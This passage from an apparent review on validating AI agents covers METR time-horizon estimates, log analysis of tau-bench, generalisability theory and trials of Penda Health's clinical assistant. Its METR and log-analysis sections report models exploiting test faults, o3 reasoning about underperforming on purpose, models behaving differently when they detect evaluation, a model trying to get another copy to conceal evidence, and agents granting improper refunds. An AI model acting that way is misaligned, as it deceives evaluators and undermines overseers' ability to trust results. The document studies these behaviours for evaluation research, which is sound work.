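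Silent mode is better suited to an agent that only reads records and drafts a report, because its actions don't change what it sees next. For other agents, staff could approve each action before the software carries it out. This would show how real customers respond, but the test would no longer be silent, and wherever staff stepped in, the rest of the run would reflect their decisions as well as the agent's.

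Most testing before launch therefore has to use simulated people, which can give misleading results. In the Oxford trial, they gave medical chatbots information that real participants left out. Yao and colleagues concede that their simulated customers sometimes accept a recommendation without checking it, but reply that real customers do this too and that agents should be able to handle it. That is reasonable, but simulated customers may make such mistakes more or less often than real ones, so a ranking based on them may not hold for a company's own customers.

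### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures how long a task an agent can complete, in terms of the time it would take a person. It has people do a set of software tasks and records their times. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of its success rate against human time. The 50% time horizon is the point at which the agent succeeds half the time. In its basic form the curve is

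$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log h - \log t)$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean that the agent works for 11 hours, or that it can do half of everything a person does in that time.

METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in its standard harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

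| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper limit of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. The largest estimate is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

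The usual rule is the most sensible for someone who wants to know whether an agent will do a job as instructed. It doesn't directly measure the model's capability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had not been there. The 11.3-hour figure isn't a safe lower limit either, since any cheating METR missed counts as success.

METR judged that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on benchmark results from OpenAI, not on the time horizon. It also had to let OpenAI review its post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The Michigan researchers, by contrast, could test Epic's sepsis model without Epic's help.

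A shortage of hard tasks, as well as cheating, can make METR's time-horizon estimates uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks and few were left to show where it would fail. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for the models hardly rises with human time. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

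In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Longer tasks help when the old ones are too easy for newer models, but open-ended tasks again raise the problem of who grades the answers.

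### Agents that respond to the test

The Epic model calculates the same score from the same numbers whether they come from a ward or a validation study. But an agent's input includes its surroundings, which may reveal that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", its term for a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded.

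Such reasoning could lower a score as well as raise it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which o3, an older OpenAI model, reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore get some wrong on purpose. In another case the paper mentions, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so a model's remarks about a test don't prove that the test changed its behaviour.

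If the agent behaves differently when its input contains signs of a test, reweighting can't correct the result. Let $z = 1$ when the input contains such signs and $z = 0$ when it doesn't. The test estimates the expected loss $E[L \mid z = 1]$, but a deployer needs $E[L \mid z = 0]$. If every test run has $z = 1$, there are no runs with $z = 0$ to give more weight to.

More runs would not help either, because they would only measure more precisely how the agent behaves when it can tell it is being tested.

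Evaluators can make tests more realistic, or run the same task with and without obvious signs that it is a test and compare the results. They can also monitor real use, where any failures affect real people.

METR found the overt cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported similar behaviour inside the company. METR argues that if OpenAI could detect this, it would probably also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. But METR would be more worried by a later model that showed far less of this behaviour, since it might have learned to hide it. In one incident that OpenAI reported, Sol had already tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence.

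A clean result is therefore hard to interpret, because either better behaviour or better concealment could produce it. METR says that a conventional test before release can't settle which it is, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a similar caution to the model's system card, saying that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

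### Reading the logs

METR's usual rule works only if someone examines what the agent did as well as whether it passed. Kirgis and colleagues argue that every serious evaluation of agents should include log analysis, a systematic study of what the agent received, what it did at each step and how the grader scored it. They want evaluators to decide first what they are looking for and check that the logs are complete. Evaluators then write a rubric for the behaviour, which a language model usually applies, and compare the resulting verdicts with human judgments on logs they didn't use to write the rubric.

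They tried this on the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, using runs by 13 models. They searched for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that better models failed more often than weaker ones, and then checked each suspect task by hand. Half of the tasks were faulty. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without those 25 tasks, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

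The increase reflects the tasks more than the agents. An average of 20.8% over 50 tasks adds up to 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% over the remaining 25 adds up to 10. The faulty tasks had therefore contributed only 0.4 of a task between them, so agents almost never passed one five times in a row. Removing them necessarily nearly doubled the average. Since the researchers looked for faults among tasks with low scores, they might also have removed some that were merely hard. But another team had separately found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, so this probably explains little of the result. Sierra has since corrected many of the tasks.

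GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but their logs differed in the 13 sound tasks where the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. In those tasks, GPT-4 Turbo gave an improper refund, credit or upgrade about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models are old and 13 tasks is a small sample, but a company whose customers often ask for exceptions would want to know this before choosing between them.

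Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that evaluators should just write better benchmarks. Better benchmarks would help, but nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find, and tau-bench's faults remained after more than 40 trial runs of each shop task and the researchers' attempts to remove ambiguities. The second is that only outcomes matter, so an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. This is a good argument about finished work, but a test is meant to predict future work, and a shortcut that depends on a flaw in the test won't be there in a real job.

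The third objection is harder to dismiss. Reading long logs at scale takes a language model, which has the same weaknesses as any model grader and must itself be evaluated. This reading also costs money that could pay for more test runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, and that careful reading of a few logs is often worth more than extra runs. Their reply is convincing for behaviour that leaves a clear trace, such as an improper refund, but less so for a model that hides what it is doing, because the written reasoning that evaluators rely on may not reveal it.

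Some errors also take an expert to recognise. In one of Wu and colleagues' runs, the agent split the patients' follow-up into too many intervals. This inflated a measure of how well its model ranked the patients, from 0.749 to 0.867. The output looked like a good result, and the researchers found the mistake by comparing the figure with the published analysis and then reading the code. A new analysis would have no published result to compare with.

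## Whether external validation can be defined for an agent

Correcting a benchmark's faulty tasks makes its score more accurate, but a hospital or an airline still needs to know which tasks the score covers. External validation estimates performance in a target population, and a general-purpose agent may not have one. There are four plausible answers. External validation may be impossible to define for an agent. Evaluators may be able to define it for one narrow use at a time, or for many uses by treating sites, prompts and versions as samples. Or perhaps they should instead ask whether test results predict results in use.

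### No: an open task has no population to sample

The target population for T-MACS is patients who arrive at an emergency department with chest pain. A general-purpose agent might have to deal with a spreadsheet, then a lease, then a broken web server. Nobody has a list of all the tasks people will give it, so nobody can draw a random sample of them.

A formal definition of generality doesn't avoid the problem. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, write $f_M(t)$ for the performance of model $M$ on task $t$, and $Q$ for a probability distribution over tasks. They define the model's generality as its average performance:

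$$E_G(M) = E_{t \sim Q}[\,f_M(t)\,]$$

This is the same kind of average as the expected loss in external validation, with tasks in place of patients, and someone has to choose $Q$. Dhar and colleagues ask only for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, without specifying the population of tasks it should represent.

Which agent is better can depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose agent A completes 95% of booking changes and 55% of refund disputes, while agent B completes 80% of both. If disputes make up a share $p$ of the work, A's average is $0.95 - 0.4p$, which exceeds B's only when disputes are less than 37.5% of the work. Existing benchmarks don't establish which mix to use, because their tasks are a convenience sample, as *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) points out.

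A developer can still publish a general score for "competence" or "safety" and claim that it reflects an ability that carries over to new tasks. That is a claim of construct validity, an idea the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955. Unlike a sepsis score, which a hospital can check against cases of sepsis, a competence score has no single outcome to check it against, so its defenders need indirect evidence, such as agreement between different tests of the same ability.

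*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares how four safety benchmarks rank twelve models and finds little agreement. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match, was 0.10, while four random rankings would average 0.25. Each benchmark may measure its own risk well, or some may be too noisy to measure anything. Either way, averaging them into one safety score would make little sense.

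Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, show how a test can lack construct validity. A model that correctly answers questions about itself may understand its situation, or it may have memorised the answers. They rated 19 studies of dangerous properties such as deception and self-replication, and judged that none had high external validity, meaning that a study's findings would probably hold in real use. They doubt that responsible researchers could ever achieve it for the most dangerous properties. For example, nobody should release an agent on the internet to test whether it can copy itself there.

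External validation can't be defined for an agent in general, so an agent can't be called "validated" without saying for what. But when an airline uses an agent to handle ticket changes, the population is the requests customers will send next month, and last month's requests are a reasonable sample. The requests may change once customers learn what the agent will agree to, but populations also change for fixed predictive models.

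### Yes, for one named use

An evaluator can validate a specified combination of version, configuration, task and site. The simplest example is a language model that reads a patient's data and returns one number.

Kuo, Chen and colleagues, in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT in March 2026 to estimate the risk of dying in hospital for 435 intensive care patients with a brain haemorrhage. ChatGPT was running GPT-5.3 Instant. It received the same 18 variables as an XGBoost model, a set of boosted decision trees that the researchers had trained on 1,016 other patients from the same three hospitals. They tried four prompts, with and without example patients and with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Of the 435 patients, 86 died. The counts below are approximate because they come from the published rates:

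| Predictor | AUC | Deaths flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | Survivors flagged at 0.5 | Threshold that balances the two kinds of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 50 of 86 | 17 of 349 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.3, plain prompt | 0.874 | 83 | 154 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.3, examples | 0.861 | 85 | 216 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.3, reasoning | 0.868 | 77 | 122 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.3, examples and reasoning | 0.864 | 77 | 115 | 0.74 |

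The prompt hardly changed how well GPT-5.3 ranked the patients, but it nearly doubled the number of survivors flagged at a threshold of 0.5. Part of the difference may come from the example patients, all of whom had died. A hospital would therefore have to validate the model together with its prompt and choose a threshold for that prompt.

Kuo and colleagues did not analyse calibration, and they warn against treating their results as direct evidence of miscalibration. Still, their figures show miscalibration among the patients with the highest predicted risks. With the plain prompt, about 149 patients had a predicted risk of death of 0.86 or more. If those predictions were well calibrated, at least 128 of these patients would have died, but only about 65 did.

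The test has other weaknesses. XGBoost had an advantage because it had learned from patients at the same hospitals. The researchers submitted data on all 435 patients in one batch for each prompt, so the estimate for one patient could have depended on the others. They couldn't tell exactly which version of the model the website was using. These are faults in one study, and an evaluator could avoid them by using a dated snapshot of the model, sending one patient's data at a time, repeating each request and plotting predicted against observed risk.

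Older language models were much worse at clinical prediction. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,500 records from each of two US hospitals. At Vanderbilt the models predicted whether a patient would go home within 24 hours, and at Beth Israel Deaconess whether an emergency patient would need intensive care. GPT-4's AUC was 0.63 at Vanderbilt and 0.60 at Beth Israel Deaconess, compared with 0.85 and 0.89 for boosted trees trained on local data. Its Brier score at Vanderbilt was 0.251, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by predicting 50% for every patient.

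Their results also show why an evaluator shouldn't rely on the Brier score alone. At Beth Israel, GPT-3.5 scored 0.060, far better than GPT-4's 0.219 (lower is better), even though its AUC of 0.52 was barely above chance. GPT-3.5 probably got a good Brier score because few patients needed intensive care and it gave nearly everyone a low risk.

Newer language models sometimes match local models. *ClinicRealm* disputes the assumption that language models are generally worse at clinical prediction. Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, predicted which patients sent home from an emergency department would return within nine days and need admission. At Weill Cornell in New York, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an AUC of 0.746, compared with 0.723 for the best local model. At Vanderbilt, GPT-5 mini had an AUC of 0.789, compared with 0.799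 for a simple logistic regression, a difference which chance could easily explain.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the value of a language model depends on the site. That is plausible, but they used a different commercial model at each hospital, so they can't separate the effect of the site from that of the model. Qwen3-8B, the one model they ran at both, didn't beat the best local model at either.

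The same method works for some tasks that involve more than one risk estimate. *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* reports an external validation of TRoB-1, a language model that uses passages selected by a reviewer to judge how likely a clinical trial is to be biased. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* reports that Lang1, a language model fine-tuned for five hospital tasks, was well calibrated on all five and worked at an outside health system.

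The difficulty of validating a language model therefore depends on how it is used, not on its architecture. Evaluators can validate a language model used as a mortality score, but the same weights used in a chat interface would raise all the problems of the Oxford trial.

### What TRIPOD+AI and TRIPOD-LLM ask for

Reporting guidelines have had to adapt to the same difference. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for papers about prediction models. Researchers use it to report how they defined the predictors and the outcome, how many patients they had, how they handled missing data and how well the model performed. Yost and colleagues say that it assumes a fixed dataset with defined inputs and outputs.

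Language models break that assumption even for a narrow task. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* notes that these models can give different outputs for the same input. It is also hard to establish that the test data are independent of the training data, because developers train the models on vast amounts of public text. The newer TRIPOD-LLM checklist and similar guidelines therefore cover the prompt, random variation in the output and the model's version. An agent's evaluators would also need to report the rest of its configuration, such as its tools and permissions.

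Few researchers follow the new guidelines. Yost and colleagues cite an analysis of radiology studies in which 43.0% gave their full prompts, 21.5% gave the model's version and the date they used it, and 17.2% gave the settings that control randomness. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviews eight studies of cancer chatbots. None reported its prompts in full, and only one mentioned TRIPOD-LLM. Without these details, another hospital can't tell whether it is installing the system that the researchers tested. (With them, it still has to judge whether the test was any good, since a checklist for reporting doesn't assess that.)

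A named use may also have to be very narrow. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes PHMForge, a benchmark on which agents predict faults in industrial machines. The pass rate was 84.1% for bearings but 42.7% for motors, although the tasks had the same format. Rewriting requests in the vaguer language of a machine operator lowered the pass rate from 80.6% to 48.6%. A company that validated an agent for "machine maintenance" using precise questions about bearings would greatly overestimate how well it handles motors or vaguer requests.

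The number of uses grows quickly when each is defined narrowly. A company with five sites, four prompts and three model versions has 60 combinations to test, and it may change a prompt before it finishes.

### Yes, if sites and configurations are a sample

School examiners have a similar problem, because a pupil's essay mark depends on the question and the marker as well as the pupil. In 1972 Cronbach and colleagues published generalisability theory, which treats the question and the marker as samples from all those the school could have used, and estimates how much each contributes to the variation in marks. For an agent, the sampled conditions would be tasks, sites, prompts and versions.

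Here is an invented example. Suppose an agent's success rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between sites, 8 between configurations and 6 between versions, and that these effects are independent and simply add up. An evaluator tests one combination on 2,000 cases, and the agent succeeds in 80% of them. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{2000}} \approx 0.009$$

or 0.9 points, so the usual 95% margin is less than 2 points either way. But that margin applies only to the combination the evaluator tested.

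A company that wants to use another version, with another configuration, at another site needs to know how far its success rate could be from 80%. Both combinations can differ from the overall average, so each effect counts twice. The variance of the difference is

$$2\,(5^2 + 8^2 + 6^2) + 0.9^2 \approx 251$$

Its square root is 15.8, and 1.96 times that is 31 points. Testing 20,000 cases would still leave a margin of 31 points. The table shows what would reduce it:

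| What the evaluator tests | What is new for the company | 95% margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| One combination, 2,000 cases | Site, configuration and version | 31 points |
| One combination, 2,000 cases | Configuration only | 22 points |
| One combination, 2,000 cases | Version only | 17 points |
| One combination, 2,000 cases | Site only | 14 points |
| One combination, 2,000 cases | Nothing | 2 points |
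| 20 different combinations, 100 cases each | Site, configuration and version | 23 points |

The row where nothing is new represents validation of one named use. Spreading the same 2,000 cases over 20 combinations narrows the margin a lot because it gives a better estimate of the average. But even unlimited testing of other combinations would leave a margin of 22 points, since the new combination has its own deviation from that average. The analysis of 469 cardiovascular models found the same kind of minimum margin with the site as the only condition.

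The example is simplified. A margin of 31 points around 80% reaches 111%, which is impossible, so real analyses usually work with log-odds. The example also leaves out interactions, such as a prompt that works well at one site and badly at another. It also requires the evaluator to know the standard deviations, and a standard deviation estimated at 5 points from four sites would have a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 19 points.

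Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to 22 agent benchmarks. They wanted to know how reliably a benchmark ranks models if it runs each on $n_i$ tasks with $n_a$ scaffolds (the software around the model):

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance in ability between models. The terms $\sigma_{IM}^2$ and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ measure how much a model's advantage depends on the task and on the scaffold, respectively, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance. A value of 1 means the ranking reflects only lasting differences between the models. Adding tasks shrinks every error term except $\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a$, which shrinks only if the evaluator tries more scaffolds.

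On nine benchmarks from one large leaderboard, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking complete systems (a model plus its scaffold), but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Adding infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability for ranking models by at most 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one helped more, raising projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

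The high figures for complete systems are reassuring for a company choosing between finished agents, but they concern rankings. Hardy and colleagues found the scores themselves much less reliable, and a hospital needs the score to decide whether an agent is safe enough. The study's estimates of scaffold effects are also rough, because six of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds. Safety data are even more limited. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.25 for ranking five models across four scaffolds and four safety benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

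A more basic objection is that some of these conditions are not sampled. The theory requires that the new condition and the tested ones can be treated as draws from the same population. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore treats prompt wordings as a sample only if they keep the task, the answer format and the scoring the same. It treats the choice of model as fixed and recommends reporting how much the results depend on it.

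That distinction applies well to agents. Evaluators can reasonably sample sites, tasks and minor changes in wording, but not new versions or substantial changes to the prompt. An airline that tests an agent at ten airports may learn a good deal about how it will perform at an eleventh. But a vendor doesn't pick its next version at random from a pool of similar ones, and a company usually rewrites a prompt because it wants different behaviour. Past updates would be a poor guide to one that changes how a model reasons, as the update to GPT-4 did between March and June 2023.

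### Do test results forecast results in use?

Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable ranking on benchmark-like tasks doesn't establish that the benchmark represents real use. Predictive validity addresses this problem directly. A test has predictive validity if its results forecast a later outcome that people care about, as when applicants who do well on an aptitude test later do better at the job. To check for it, the evaluator has to compare test results with later outcomes for a good number of agents, but doesn't have to list every task an agent might face.

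Patel and colleagues want leaderboards to rank agents by predictive validity instead of average score. They define it as the correlation between an agent's rank on the test and its rank on data outside the test, and suggest three ways to measure it:

- hold back some of the benchmark's scenarios and see whether the ranking stays the same
- rank agents on some kinds of equipment, such as chillers, and test them on another, such as hydraulic pumps
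- reword the requests, rename the machines or add irrelevant details

They say their concern would not matter if rankings usually carried over with a correlation of 0.85 or more, and they promise to publish that their position was refuted if a controlled experiment contradicts it.

Patel and colleagues' best evidence comes from a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. The organisers scored entries on public tasks and then on hidden ones. For planning, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 among 20 teams. The average score was 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. The 20 teams had only eight different public scores, so many were tied. For carrying out the plans, the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the 95% interval ran from −0.64 to 0.45. Patel and colleagues rightly call that result only suggestive.

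They also cite an analysis of six varied agent benchmarks, which found rank correlations between benchmarks of 0.32 to 0.85. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation in agents' ranks on one benchmark that their ranks on another account for, which is about 10% at the low end and 72% at the high end. A buyer could learn very little or a lot from a benchmark, depending on how closely it resembles the intended work.

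All of this evidence compares one test with another. Patel and colleagues admit that they have no data linking rankings to results in deployed systems, such as how often operators overrule an agent or how many incidents it prevents. They ran no new experiments, and the fourteen studies they draw on are unpublished and all extend the same benchmark. They make a good case for measuring predictive validity, but they don't establish how much of it any test has.

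Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, compared language models' ratings with an outcome outside the test. They asked 16 models to rate the teaching in transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. Trained observers had already rated the same lessons, and the researchers also had estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned over the year. The models that agreed more with the observers did not agree more with the pupils' progress, and in many cases agreed with it less. Taking a vote among the models made this worse. Choosing a model by its agreement with the observers could therefore mean choosing one of the worst at recognising lessons that help children learn.

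Estimates of pupils' progress are noisy, and one lesson is a small part of a year's teaching, so even a perfect rater's scores would correlate only modestly with those estimates. But noise alone would not usually make a positive relationship look negative. The result is also a reason for caution about rubrics, because a rubric grader can agree with physicians and still reward advice that doesn't help patients.

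A high rank correlation between test scores and success in use doesn't show that any agent is good enough. Suppose five agents score 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% on a test, and 60%, 55%, 50%, 45% and 40% in use. The rank correlation is 1, but a company that needs 90% should reject all five. To judge whether an agent is good enough, an evaluator has to predict its actual success rate, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* finds that scores are much harder to predict than rankings.

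Predictive validity has one large advantage over validating a named version. If the relationship between test scores and later results held across several generations of models, the test would remain useful after the vendor retired the agents originally studied. Showing this would require results from many deployments, including some of agents with mediocre test scores, which companies have little reason to deploy.

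## The Penda Health study: testing the whole system in use

When an organisation can't rely on a test to predict how a system will perform in use, it can measure that performance directly. It gives the system to randomly chosen staff and compares outcomes for the people they serve with outcomes for people served by other staff. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, took part in two such studies in 2025. Both tested AI Consult, a language-model assistant that checks clinicians' work as they write it up. In the earlier study, clinicians with the assistant made fewer mistakes. The later study, a formal clinical trial, found no clear difference in patient outcomes.

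### How AI Consult works

Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. An early version of AI Consult waited for them to click a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 runs by itself, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe:

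1. The clinician fills in a field of the electronic record, such as the notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines, and moves on to another.
2. The software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o, with a prompt that contains Kenyan guidelines, details of Penda's clinics and worked examples.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician can ignore, and red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.
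4. The clinician decides what to do. If the clinician changes the record, the software runs the check again.

Penda had to experiment with when to run the check. At first it ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult from 30 January to 18 April 2025. In total, 57 clinicians had access and 49 did not. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but their figures for the two groups, 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579. For clinicians without access, AI Consult ran without displaying its alerts, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen.

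A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They didn't know that the study was about an AI assistant. They rated four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 1 or 2 as an error. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with access:

| Part of the visit | First month | Main period, from 1 March |
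|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the main period, the assistant prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Together with the percentages in the table, these rates imply that, by the panel's standards, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

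The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect. But they didn't know which clinicians had the assistant, so random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one.

A bigger problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters with it and 490 without. Some of the improvement in history-taking may therefore be better recording. Better recording is less likely to explain the improvement in prescriptions, where the physicians also found fewer inappropriate medicines in the assisted group.

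GPT-4.1's ratings of the same kind of records showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, a much larger reduction than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues suggest this is because the clinicians had already revised their notes in response to a language model. An evaluation that relied only on a model grader might have overstated the benefit.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 39% answered. Of those whose clinician had the assistant, 3.8% did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, and chance could easily explain the difference. Whether patients went elsewhere for treatment was also an unreliable guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

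### Getting clinicians to use it

In the first weeks, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the assistant was often too slow, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. From March, Penda appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the assistant, coached clinicians individually, and showed them how their record of resolving alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with access to the assistant and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

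Korom and colleagues credit this work for the larger effect in the main period. It probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. The 95% interval for the reduction in treatment errors was −3.0% to 11.1% in the first month and 6.8% to 18.3% afterwards. A rough calculation from those intervals gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference between the two periods. Penda also revised the prompt and the software during the first month, so the study can't separate the effect of coaching from the effect of a better tool. Assisted visits took a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 for unassisted visits.

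OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and reporting. It employed seven of the paper's 18 authors, and Penda employed ten others. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much these interests could have affected the result, but they don't replace an independent study.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a more independent test in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis, though two of the authors hold stock options in Penda. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025.

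The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and being harmed by something like a missed diagnosis. Researchers telephoned the patients, and a panel of six family physicians judged each case without knowing whether the clinician had used the assistant.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the assistant (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. An odds ratio below 1 favours the assistant, so the adjustment reversed the direction of the result. This probably happened because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients had a clinician with the assistant, while at another only 90 of 675 did. If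 assisted clinicians worked more often in clinics where treatment failed more often anyway, the raw figures would make the assistant look worse than it was.

The adjustment is reasonable, but the benefit appears only after it and could still be due to chance, so the evidence is weak. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the assistant prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 prevented to one caused. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

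The trial was too small to detect an effect of that size because it was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients, according to the standard formula and the trial's assumptions about how similar one clinician's patients are.

The trial also differed from the earlier study in ways that could have reduced the effect. Nobody encouraged clinicians to use the assistant, and they fully followed only 19.5% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, so some clinicians in the unassisted group may already have learned from AI Consult. Clinicians in that study had come to trigger fewer red alerts even on the first check of a visit.

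Experts were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had assistance, with odds about 1.7 times as high. Most primary care patients recover regardless of what the clinician does, so better decisions may make little difference within 14 days.

No serious adverse event appeared to result from the assistant. But with 4,693 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,600, or 250 a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits.

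### What a trial measures that a benchmark can't

Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. AI Consult reads only what clinicians type, so Njeri had to detect the heart murmur herself, with a stethoscope. She then referred the child to a specialist. A benchmark could score the model's comments on her notes, but it could not test whether she would listen to the child's chest.

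Instead of comparing a model's output with a label, a trial compares outcomes for people. If $Y(1)$ is a patient's outcome when the clinician has the assistant and $Y(0)$ is the outcome when the clinician doesn't, the trial estimates

$$\Delta = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$$

This formula doesn't include the model's output, so nobody has to decide which reply was correct. The assistant may change what happens to the patient. That would spoil an ordinary validation, but it is the effect a trial measures. The Oxford trial of chatbots also tested people and models together, but with invented patients.

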